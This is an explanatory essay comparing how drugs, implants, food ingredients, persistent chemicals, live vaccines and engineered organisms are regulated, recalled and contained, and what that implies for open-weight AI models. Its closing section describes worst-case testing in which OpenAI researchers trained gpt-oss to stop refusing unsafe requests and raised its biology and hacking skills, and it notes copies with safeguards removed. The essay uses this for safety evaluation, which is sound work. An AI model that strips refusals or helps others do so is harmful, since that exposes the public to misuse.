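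If a lead has a 5 percent chance of breaking during the rest of a patient's life, and one break in 20 is fatal, leaving it in carries a 0.25 percent risk of death. If one removal in 200 is fatal, taking it out carries a 0.5 percent risk, which is twice as high. A young patient has decades in which the lead could break, so the chance of a break might be 20 percent. Leaving the lead in would then carry a 1 percent risk, and removal would be safer. So even after a regulator announces a recall for everyone, doctors have to decide patient by patient whether to remove the lead.

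### Devices that pass because they resemble older ones

Some faulty implants reach patients without a clinical trial. Makers must show the FDA that the riskiest new devices are safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices go through a quicker process called clearance, which often requires no evidence from patients. Instead, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

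DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, got its ASR artificial hip cleared this way in 2005. Its ball and socket were both metal, and in some patients they shed particles that damaged the surrounding muscle and bone. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip's chain of equivalence claims back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Nobody had tested the ASR's combination of parts in a clinical trial before surgeons began using it.

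Each step in such a chain can be reasonable. If every new hip may differ from the previous one by 5 percent in some important dimension, the tenth can differ from the first by about 55 percent, although no single comparison would reveal it. Developers who measure the marginal risk of an open AI model against the latest existing one can miss a large cumulative increase in the same way. A recalled device can also serve as the comparison for a new one, unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market.

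From 2007, Australia's national register of joint replacements showed that surgeons were having to replace the ASR hip unusually often. DePuy withdrew it there in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, when about 93,000 patients had one. In British data, roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Hospitals could return unused hips, but patients who had one had to have scans and blood tests for metal. Replacing an artificial hip is harder than putting in the first one, so doctors generally left a hip alone if it was causing no trouble.

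In 2011, a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that clearance was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept clearance but has required full applications for metal-on-metal hips since 2016.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Device makers can repair an implant without surgery by updating its software. In 2017 the FDA approved an update for about 465,000 pacemakers that hackers could have reprogrammed from nearby. Patients went to a clinic, where the update took about three minutes.

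Normally, a company that makes a significant change to an approved or cleared device must apply again. This is awkward for makers of devices that use AI, who may want to retrain the AI every few months as new data come in. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it plans to make in the original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

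FDA guidance asks for three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data the company will use, how it will retrain the software, the tests a new version must pass and how the company will deliver it to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change could affect another.

For example, a company might sell software that finds strokes on brain scans. At approval, the software catches 90 percent of strokes and correctly clears 88 percent of healthy patients. The plan lets the company retrain it on images from new scanners if each new version does at least as well on 2,000 scans that the developers have never used for training. If a new version catches 93 percent of strokes but clears only 85 percent of healthy patients, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants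 the software to find tumors as well, it has to submit a new application.

The law also guards against the kind of drift that affected hip implants. A competitor seeking clearance based on similarity must compare its product with the version of the device that the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

A change control plan depends on the company at every step. The company decides when to retrain the software, keeps the test scans away from its developers, knows which version each hospital is running and can restore the previous version if something goes wrong. A hospital that modified the software itself would be acting outside the plan and could take on a manufacturer's legal duties, and the FDA can find and inspect a hospital.

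None of this works for a stranger who has downloaded an open-weight model. The developer could follow a plan for its own later versions, but the stranger has promised nothing, may be trying to make the very changes the plan excludes, and has no reason to run the tests. The FDA can approve future changes in advance because the plan limits them, but nobody can limit how people change public weights.

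### Food ingredients that companies judge for themselves

American food law treats similar ingredients in two different ways. Since 1958, companies have had to petition the FDA before using a new food additive and show with reasonable certainty that it will do no harm at the intended level of use. The FDA cannot approve an additive that causes cancer in people or animals.

Congress made an exception for substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, known as GRAS, so the FDA does not have to review ingredients like salt and vinegar. But the exception also covers new substances if enough published science supports their safety, and a company can decide for itself whether the evidence is enough. Companies have been able to sell such ingredients for nearly 70 years without telling the FDA, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026).

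Many companies voluntarily tell the FDA when they conclude that a food ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). The FDA may reply that it has no questions, or that the company has not given a sufficient basis for its conclusion. A company that expects a bad answer can ask the agency to stop evaluating. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that 231 of the 1,215 notices the FDA had resolved ended with the agency ceasing its evaluation. Under the current rules, this has no legal consequences, so the company can keep selling the ingredient if it still considers it safe.

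The experts are rarely independent. For a 2013 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Neltner and colleagues reviewed 451 voluntary notices to the FDA. In every case, the people who had judged the ingredient safe were employees of the company, employees of a consulting firm it had chosen, or members of a panel that the company or the firm had picked. The notices came only from companies willing to show the FDA their reasoning.

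In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest sold a lentil dish containing tara flour, a protein-rich powder from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA had never reviewed the flour as a food ingredient. Customers reported severe stomach pain and liver trouble, and some had their gallbladders removed. The company recalled the dish in June, about two months after launching it. The FDA eventually counted 393 reports of illness, 133 of them involving people who had gone to hospital. Daily Harvest blamed the tara flour, though the FDA never confirmed the cause. In 2024, about two years after the recall, the agency announced that tara flour did not qualify as generally recognized as safe.

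### What a food recall can reach

Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order a recall of contaminated food, or food with an undeclared allergen, if it is likely to cause serious injury or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily, and companies nearly always do. The FDA issued its first order only in 2018, to a maker of kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. It has similar powers over medical devices and over biologics such as Elevidys, but it has long lacked the power to order recalls of most ordinary drugs. For those drugs, it can ask the company for a recall, go to court to seize the stock, or begin withdrawing approval.

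A recall can remove food from shelves and kitchens only if people hear about it. In late 2023 WanaBana recalled pouches of apple puree because their cinnamon contained lead, which can permanently damage a child's brain. The FDA later found that Dollar Tree stores had left pouches on their shelves for weeks after the recall. Even a perfect recall could not have removed the lead that children had already eaten.

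An ingredient's harm can also go unnoticed because it develops slowly and looks like a common illness. Food companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, for decades and treated them as generally recognized as safe. The oils raise the risk of heart disease, and as with Vioxx, nobody could tell whose heart attacks they had caused. The FDA decided only in 2015 that the oils did not qualify, and gave most companies three years to remove them.

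### The proposed reform

In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to look for a way to stop manufacturers from certifying substances as safe without notifying the agency. The FDA proposed a rule in August 2026. The health department says the rule would require manufacturers to notify the FDA when they conclude that a substance is generally recognized as safe, and would expand the public list of notices.

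The proposal would not turn these ingredients into additives that need approval. Companies could go on selling a substance before and during the notification process, according to *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026). Gibson Dunn describes a 45-day check before the FDA accepts a notice, then a 180-day review that the agency could extend twice, by 90 days each time. People could therefore eat an ingredient for more than a year before the FDA had formed a view of it, even if the company sent its notice on the first day of sale.

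For one year, companies could register ingredients already on the market with a short submission that leaves out the safety data. The penalty for ignoring the rule is also mild, since the FDA says only that it would consider noncompliance when choosing which substances to review. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, welcomed the proposal but objected to both weaknesses. Consumer Reports pointed out that manufacturers would still judge their own ingredients.

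The FDA may not be able to go much further on its own. Its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, spoke of "respecting the limitation to our authority," and Gibson Dunn notes that some lawyers doubt whether the agency can require even notification without a new law. HHS has urged Congress to pass one. Staffing is another constraint. *RFK Jr’s food policy priorities need more resources to implement* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the FDA, said the agency would need more support to run a mandatory system. The rule was still a proposal in December 2026, when the FDA extended the public comment period (Beach, 2026, *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*).

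Even so, a duty to notify the FDA would help, because the agency cannot review or remove an ingredient it does not know exists. A similar duty for developers of open-weight models would be easy to meet but would add less, because publishing the weights already reveals that the model exists.

### Which tools need a product that someone controls

Drug, device and food law use largely the same tools. Some apply before release, while others depend on the maker, or someone else the regulator can reach, still controlling the product or its users afterwards.

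| Tool | Example | What it requires after release |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tests for riskier products | Full applications for metal-on-metal hips | Nothing |
| Burden of proof on the maker | Additive petitions | Nothing |
| Trials that grow in steps | Phases 1 to 3 | Nothing, but the maker must control supply during the trials |
| Reports and follow-up | 15 years of checks after some gene therapies | A way to find users and connect the harm to the product |
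| Warnings and limits on use | The boxed warning on Elevidys | Users or professionals who will follow them |
| Changes approved in advance | Retraining stroke software | A maker who controls every change |
| Stopping supply | The Elevidys pause | Users who need new units from the maker |
| Recall | Vioxx | Units that the maker can retrieve or disable |

The first two tools would carry over most easily to open-weight models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA demands more tests and closer monitoring for riskier or more novel products, and companies have to prove their case at each stage of approval. A regulator could do the same before a developer publishes a model's weights. But in medicine, the later tools make up for some of what these early checks miss.

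A developer can partly reproduce trials that grow in steps by hosting a model for more and more users before publishing its weights. But publishing the weights is still a jump to unlimited exposure, as if a drug company went from a phase 2 trial to giving everyone in the world the recipe and the means to make the drug.

Reports after release would still be useful, but a rise in an already common harm would be hard to trace to a single product, as it was with trans fat.

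Warnings only work if the people who read them want to avoid the harm. The boxed warning on Elevidys can work because doctors and families are trying to keep the patient alive. A similar warning could persuade a hospital not to run a faulty open model. But a warning that a model is good at breaking into hospitals would help a criminal who wants to do that find the right model.

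## How regulators treat chemicals and organisms that persist or spread after release

A hospital usually knows which patients received a gene therapy or a faulty implant, so doctors can at least monitor them. Nobody has a list of everyone exposed to a chemical in groundwater or to a live virus that spreads from child to child. Regulators have dealt with such chemicals and viruses for decades, and some of their mistakes are still causing harm.

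### Old chemicals and new ones

When the US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it let some 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to run any particular safety tests. The EPA could order tests, but it generally had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which it often could not do because nobody had tested the chemical.

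Removing a chemical already on the market was harder still. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, which doctors had long known to cause cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. Congress changed these rules in 2016. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before a company can sell it, and is reviewing existing ones in order of priority.

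The European Union puts more of the burden on companies. Under REACH, its main chemicals law since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and submit data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. This rule, known as "no data, no market", also covers chemicals already on sale before 2007, which companies had to register in stages by 2018. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks that the registration file is complete but does not approve the chemical, which the company may then sell unless the authorities later restrict it.

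Yearly tonnage is a poor guide to the danger of a chemical that does not break down. Suppose a company sells 0.9 tonnes a year, just under the limit for registration, and all of it ends up in a river basin. If half of the chemical in the basin breaks down every month, the basin never holds much more than 0.1 tonnes. If none of it breaks down, the basin holds 45 tonnes after 50 years without the company ever having to register the chemical.

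### What it costs to find out late

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in nature because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. Manufacturers have made them since the 1940s for products such as nonstick pans, rain jackets and firefighting foam. In the United States, the two best-known PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, were among the chemicals that the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act left on the market.

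By the late 1970s 3M, the main American manufacturer, knew that these chemicals were building up in its workers' blood, but it did not announce until 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. DuPont had used PFOA since 1951 at a West Virginia plant that made Teflon, and the chemical got into the local drinking water. After residents sued, DuPont agreed to pay for a study of the people exposed, about 69,000 of whom took part. In 2012, about 60 years after the plant began using PFOA, the scientists in charge reported probable links between the chemical and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

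The cost of PFAS pollution is still growing. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, gives an estimate of €52 billion to €84 billion a year for PFAS-related healthcare in Europe. Water companies can filter PFAS out of drinking water, but nobody has an affordable way to clean whole rivers or all the polluted soil.

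Stopping production of PFOS helped. The human body slowly gets rid of the chemical, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 percent between 1999 and 2018. A late withdrawal can therefore do a lot of good if people's exposure comes mainly from new products, but it does much less for a town whose groundwater is already polluted.

Late discovery also limits what a regulator can demand. EU law sets maximum levels for some PFAS in food, but according to Huppe, auditors calculated that eating 7 grams of anchovies at the legal maximum would put a person over the tolerable weekly intake. A stricter limit would protect people better but could take a lot of ordinary food off the market.

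### Restricting a whole family of chemicals

The European Court of Auditors found in *The EU approach to PFAS* (2026) that "no data, no market" has largely remained a theory for PFAS, because the law has not produced enough information to judge the hazards of most of them. Most PFAS are not even registered. PTFE, the coating on nonstick pans, is unregistered because it is a polymer, and REACH exempts polymers from registration.

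The EU can restrict a chemical after it is on sale, but this takes five years on average. Manufacturers often respond by switching to a similar PFAS that the restriction does not cover, which critics call regrettable substitution. The auditors count more than 1,400 PFAS in use. If the EU restricted them ten at a time and each group took five years, it would need 700 years.

To avoid this, five European countries announced a plan in July 2021 to restrict the whole PFAS family at once, and they submitted the proposal in 2023. It covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. The only use it leaves out is firefighting foam, which the EU had already restricted separately, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists.

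ECHA's risk committee backed the proposed PFAS restriction in March 2026 and recommended that any exemption come with measures to limit emissions, such as a management plan for each site. The agency's economic committee also supported the restriction in a draft opinion, with exemptions for particular uses, and companies had until 25 May to comment (Arnold & Porter, *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH*, 2026). The committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

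The restriction is not yet law. The European Commission still has to draft it and win the support of member states, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date. ECHA's June slides (2026) list eight areas, including explosives, printing and military uses, that the committees considered but did not evaluate in detail. Narrower limits on certain PFAS in clothing, shoes and cosmetics have already begun to apply (Pinsent Masons' *PFAS restrictions in footwear, clothing and cosmetics come into force in EU*). Enforcement is patchy, since a third of member states told the auditors they had made no targeted checks for banned PFAS between 2020 and 2025.

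The United States is still collecting basic facts about PFAS. In October 2023 the EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report the PFAS they had made or imported since 2011. Bergeson (2026), in *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*, was still discussing what the agency might do next with the rule.

Restricting a whole family will ban some harmless chemicals along with the dangerous ones. The five countries accepted this because chemists can create new PFAS faster than regulators can assess them. A regulator of open-weight AI models would also have to choose between restricting all modified versions of a model and assessing each one.

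### A vaccine that spreads

Unlike PFAS, which persist but do not multiply, the live viruses in the oral polio vaccine multiply in a vaccinated child's gut. They are weakened so that they rarely cause disease. The child sheds them for several weeks and can pass them on, which may immunize children who never received a dose. Polio cases have fallen by more than 99.99 percent since 1988, mainly because of this vaccine, according to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Polioviruses* (Jorba, Diop and colleagues, 2017).

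The viruses in oral polio vaccine mutate as they multiply. A vaccine virus soon runs out of children to infect if most children in a town are immune, but if many are not, it can keep circulating until it regains the ability to paralyze and causes outbreaks much like those of wild polio.

The standard vaccine protected against three types of poliovirus. Nobody has found a case of wild type 2 polio since 1999, so by the 2010s the vaccine was the only source of type 2 disease. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports that vaccine-derived outbreaks had paralyzed 686 people since 2006, more than 97 percent of them by type 2. The vaccine can also directly paralyze a child who receives it or someone in close contact with that child. The type 2 component caused up to 38 percent of those cases, or about 200 a year,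 according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's page *OPV Cessation*.

The remedy was to take type 2 out of the vaccine. Every country had to do this at almost the same time, because children born in a country after it switched would have no protection against type 2 viruses arriving from countries that had not. Even a forgotten box of the old vaccine could be dangerous. In *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation*, Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson (2016) modeled how the risk of an outbreak depended on how much old vaccine people used by accident and how long after the switch.

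According to WHO (2015), the planners would set a date only after six months without a persistent type 2 outbreak. They also required a stockpile of type 2 vaccine for emergencies, good surveillance, and secure storage or destruction of leftover type 2 material. Countries were to add at least one dose of the injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot spread.

In April 2016, 155 countries and territories changed polio vaccines within two weeks. Sutter, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain to stop VDPVs*, called it the largest and fastest vaccine rollout in history. A few countries took slightly longer. Egypt, the last in its region, finished on 12 May, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Polio Vaccine, Withdrawal of Type 2 Oral Polio Vaccine*.

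### The outbreaks after the withdrawal

Eight years later, a draft independent evaluation published by GPEI (2024) called the switch "an unqualified failure." Type 2 vaccine-derived viruses had infected or reinfected 53 countries and paralyzed more than 3,300 children, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks. The worst year was 2020, with more than 1,000 cases, after the COVID-19 pandemic had interrupted vaccination campaigns.

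The recall of the vaccine mostly worked, but it could not remove the viruses already circulating among children. Every year after the switch, more than 100 million babies were born who would not routinely receive any live type 2 vaccine, so those viruses had more and more children to infect. Leftover vaccine was a smaller problem. Large quantities remained in storage, but investigators could definitely trace only one outbreak to it, according to an annex to the evaluation, also from GPEI (2024).

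The injected vaccine was not an adequate replacement. It protects a child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut and spreading. It was also scarce. A few months after the switch, the polio program's independent monitoring board warned of a worldwide shortage and a heightened risk of outbreaks (IMB, 2016).

To stop an outbreak, health workers therefore had to bring back the live type 2 vaccine from the emergency stockpile. A quick campaign that reached nearly every child could end the outbreak, but a slow or patchy one released new vaccine viruses among children with no immunity, and some of those viruses started new outbreaks. The annex treats the supply of type 2 vaccine as a key part of the failure and says that several producers should have kept making it after the withdrawal.

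Vaccine-derived polioviruses also reached countries that had stopped using the live vaccine long before. The United States stopped in 2000, but in 2022 a type 2 vaccine-derived virus paralyzed an unvaccinated young man near New York City. Laboratories found related viruses that year in sewage in London and Jerusalem.

Keeping the old vaccine would have paralyzed children too. Before the switch, type 2 outbreaks caused about 70 cases a year, and the vaccine's type 2 component directly caused perhaps another 200. After the switch, outbreaks caused more than 400 cases a year on average. The withdrawal probably left the world worse off over those eight years, but by fewer than 3,300 cases. It might have succeeded if it had been done while fewer viruses were circulating and with enough vaccine in reserve.

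Withdrawing an open-weight AI model could go wrong in a similar way. If distribution sites removed the model, hospitals using it for defense might lose updates and support while criminals kept their copies. The hospitals would need a replacement before the withdrawal, as the children did.

### A vaccine virus redesigned to stay weak

Scientists had been working on a safer type 2 vaccine since about 2011. The original vaccine virus is weak because of a few mutations, and the most important can reverse within days in a child's gut. In the new version, nOPV2, the scientists rebuilt the part of the genome where this happens so that the virus would need several separate changes to regain its strength.

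Polioviruses can also swap pieces of their genomes with related viruses, and one swap could have replaced the whole rebuilt stretch. The scientists guarded against this by taking a piece of the genome that the virus needs to copy itself and moving it next to that stretch. A virus that swapped out the stretch would then tend to lose the essential piece too and be unable to multiply. They also altered the enzyme that copies the genome so it would make fewer errors and swaps.

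Researchers could not test the new vaccine virus on volunteers in an ordinary clinic because the volunteers might have spread it. So in 2017 the University of Antwerp built a closed village of shipping containers in a parking lot. Two groups of 15 adults lived there in turn for four weeks each. Each group received a different version of the vaccine, and staff disinfected their sewage. Larger trials in Belgium and Panama began only after researchers had studied the viruses these volunteers shed.

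In November 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) gave nOPV2 an emergency use listing, which lets countries use an unlicensed product during a health emergency while studies continue. Countries first had to show that they could watch for side effects and detect genetic changes in the virus. Nigeria and Liberia began vaccinating in March 2021, and WHO granted full prequalification, its normal endorsement for international use, in December 2023.

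The redesign made the virus much safer but did not make reversion impossible. In March 2023, after countries had given almost 600 million doses, GPEI announced that viruses descended from nOPV2 had paralyzed seven children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burundi. The program has estimated that a dose of nOPV2 is about 80 percent less likely to start an outbreak than a dose of the old type 2 vaccine. At that rate, five times as many doses of nOPV2 would start about as many outbreaks as the old vaccine, so countries still need to reach most children quickly. That was sometimes difficult because only one company, Bio Farma in Indonesia, made the vaccine for the first few years.

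### From the greenhouse to the field

The trials of nOPV2 moved from a closed village to whole countries, with checks along the way. A 2001 EU directive requires a similar progression for genetically modified organisms. Containment may be relaxed and the scale of a release increased only gradually, and only if the results of each step show that the next is safe.

Suppose a company has engineered a sugar beet to survive a weedkiller. It first grows the beet in a laboratory and a closed greenhouse, under conditions that depend on how dangerous the organism could be. To plant a trial field, it needs consent from the national authority, which might require a wide gap between the trial and other beets and tell the company to remove any plants that flower. To then sell the seeds, the company needs consent that covers the whole EU. It must submit a plan for monitoring the crop after release, covering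 both the risks that the assessment identified and effects that nobody predicted.

Consent to sell lasts no more than ten years, after which the company has to apply again with its monitoring results. An expiry date lets regulators easily correct a mistake if farmers buy new seeds every year, but it does nothing about a plant that has already established itself in the wild.

European farmers grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, mostly in Spain. Critics blame Europe's cautious approval process, which is slow and expensive, for keeping out useful crops. Politics is also part of the reason, because since 2015 national governments have been able to ban an approved crop without showing that it is unsafe.

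### Maize that only animals were supposed to eat

In 1998 the US EPA approved StarLink, a maize that Aventis had engineered to produce an insecticidal protein, before establishing whether it was safe for people to eat. The protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, which suggested that it might cause allergies, so the EPA allowed StarLink only for animal feed and industrial uses. Farmers were supposed to leave a 660-foot buffer around it and keep the harvest separate.

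In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells from a supermarket. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and companies eventually recalled more than 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on only about 0.4 percent of American maize fields, but wind had carried its pollen to neighboring fields, some farmers said nobody had told them about the restriction, and grain elevators had mixed harvests from many farms.

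The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people who might have had allergic reactions, and found no evidence that the StarLink protein was responsible. The episode still cost farmers, food companies and Aventis a lot of money, and Aventis gave up its approval for StarLink within weeks. Traces kept turning up for years, but by 2008 so little remained that the FDA stopped recommending that mills test for it.

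The restriction on StarLink maize failed because it depended on thousands of people keeping apart two kinds of grain that look the same. Withdrawing StarLink worked, though slowly, because maize can hardly survive unless farmers plant it. Once they stopped planting StarLink, each harvest diluted what was left.

### Planting before the review was complete

In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture lifted its controls on Roundup Ready alfalfa without preparing a full environmental impact statement. Monsanto had engineered this fodder crop to survive a weedkiller. Alfalfa lives for several years and bees pollinate it, so its genes can easily travel between fields. Geertson Seed Farms, which grew conventional alfalfa seed, sued together with environmental groups.

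In 2007 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law by skipping the full review. By then farmers had planted about 220,000 acres. The judge let those fields stay, with some precautions, but banned nearly all new planting until the department finished the review.

The Supreme Court overturned the ban by seven votes to one in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Anyone seeking such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely without it, even if an agency has skipped a legally required review. The majority reasoned that the department might have allowed limited planting under strict conditions, and that the growers had not shown that this would harm them. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the judge had good reason to fear the gene would spread before the review was complete.

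The ruling gave the growers some protection because it left the department's original decision void. The department completed its review and lifted the controls again in January 2011. In 2011 and 2012, researchers surveyed alfalfa growing wild in parts of three western states and found the engineered gene in about a quarter of the populations. The damage is mainly commercial, since organic farmers and exporters can lose customers if their crop contains the gene.

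*Geertson* shows how much the burden of proof matters. If the department had completed the review before lifting its controls, Monsanto would have had to wait. Once the alfalfa was planted, its opponents had to show that further planting would cause irreparable harm. Free-speech law could put a similar burden on a government that wanted to stop an AI developer from publishing weights.

### An island trial that became the release

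In the early 1990s Australian scientists hoped to use a virus to control rabbits, which were destroying farmland and native plants. They tested it on about 30 other species in a high-security laboratory and found that it infected only rabbits. In March 1995 they began field trials in fenced, quarantined pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometers off the coast of South Australia.

By early October the virus had spread to rabbits outside the pens. The scientists killed rabbits on the island to try to contain it, but within weeks it was on the mainland, hundreds of kilometers away, probably carried by flies. It killed an estimated 10 million rabbits in about eight weeks. The government was still consulting the public on whether to release the virus, and didn't approve a deliberate release until 1996.

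The virus cut rabbit numbers by as much as 95 percent in some dry areas, and native plants recovered, which pleased many farmers and ecologists. The laboratory tests had correctly predicted which animals the virus would infect, but they did not show how well an island would contain it. Nobody could have recalled the virus if it had proved dangerous to native animals.

New Zealand's government refused to import the same virus in July 1997. Within weeks it was killing rabbits there. Farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it by blending the organs of infected rabbits and spraying the mixture onto bait.

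A small trial limits harm only if the product cannot spread far on its own. Suppose each infected animal infects R others on average. If R is below 1, a trial that starts with N infections will lead to about

N / (1 − R)

in total. With 1,000 infections at the start, that is 2,000 if R is 0.5 and 10,000 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the size of the trial offers little protection, because even a single escaped infection can start an epidemic.

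### Gene drives

This problem is especially serious for gene drives. An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If the drive always works and does not harm its carriers, and makes up a share q of the copies of that gene in one generation, the share without it in the next is

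(1 − q)².

Starting from 1 percent, the drive reaches about 92 percent after eight generations and more than 99 percent after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at 1 percent on average.

Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London reported that a drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. A drive like this harms some of its carriers, which would slow its spread, but it could still cross borders into countries that had never agreed to it.

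Target Malaria, a research group led from Imperial College, planned to work up to releasing gene-drive mosquitoes in steps. In 2019 it released several thousand engineered male mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso. They had no gene drive and were sterile, so they could not pass on the modification. On 11 August 2025 it released a second kind, also without a gene drive. These males were fertile but had mostly sons, and the modification would fade from the population over some generations.

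Later that month, after local activists campaigned against the project, Burkina Faso's government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its work in the country and destroy its samples. The country's biosafety agency had authorized the release, and Target Malaria said it had followed national law. The order could still be effective because the mosquitoes already released could not establish a permanent population. If they had carried a working gene drive, the order might have come too late to stop them from spreading.

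Researchers have learned from the steps so far how engineered mosquitoes survive and disperse, and how to work with local people. These steps cannot fully show what a gene drive would do in the wild, because the first release that could show it might be permanent. Some scientists are therefore developing drives that weaken after a number of generations. These would allow a trial in the wild, but they would have to be released repeatedly to keep mosquito numbers down.

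### Why some limits held and others failed

Containment, built-in limits and small steps worked best when they did not depend on the cooperation of people the developer would never meet. The volunteers in Antwerp had agreed to stay in their village, and sterile mosquitoes cannot breed regardless of what people do. By contrast, the rule restricting StarLink maize to animal feed depended on every farmer and grain elevator that handled it. Containment also has to stop anything that could carry the product out, and the pens on Wardang Island did not stop flies.

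Late withdrawal worked best when the product needed fresh supplies to persist. StarLink corn declined without new planting, and PFOS levels in blood fell after production stopped, but type 2 polioviruses kept multiplying without new vaccine doses.

Withdrawing an open-weight AI model late would resemble the polio case more than the StarLink one, because existing copies would keep working without new supply. Use restrictions would be at least as hard to enforce as the rule on StarLink. Hosting a model is a form of containment that ends when the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

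Once an AI model's weights are published, only built-in limits remain, and they would have to be stronger than those in the oral polio vaccine nOPV2. The vaccine virus mutates at random, and the scientists who redesigned it could work out which mutations were likely to make it dangerous. A safeguard in published weights would have to withstand skilled people trying to remove it.

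## Whether tests before release can predict what modified copies will do

A regulator deciding whether to approve an open-weight model has to judge every model that someone could make from the published weights by training them further, removing the refusals, merging them with another model or connecting them to new tools. Some of these versions appear quickly. The Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with their safeguards removed have appeared since OpenAI published the model in August 2025.

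### Why an ordinary test gives only a minimum

A model that writes a working exploit in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or further training. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point put potentially harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It asked one question at a time and didn't try again after a refusal. The center calls every figure a lower bound, because an ordinary user would try again within minutes.

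A worst-case test aims for the most a model could do. A skilled team removes the refusals, trains the model on dangerous tasks, gives it tools and then measures its ability. Tse and colleagues say that such tests provide tighter upper bounds than ordinary ones. Strictly speaking, though, the result is still a minimum, because no team can try everything:

best result in the tests ≤ best result anyone could get.

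The test result is an upper limit only for people less capable than the testers. Suppose the published version of a model scores 20 on a hacking test, and 50 after a leading developer's engineers spend a month improving it. A criminal gang with fewer engineers and chips will probably not get past 50. A rival AI company might, and so might the gang in two years, once better training methods are public.

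### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

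The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks for the final test.

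The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

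The extra training barely helped with hacking. The score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and dropping promising approaches too early.

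OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either field. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but it did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve what METR published.

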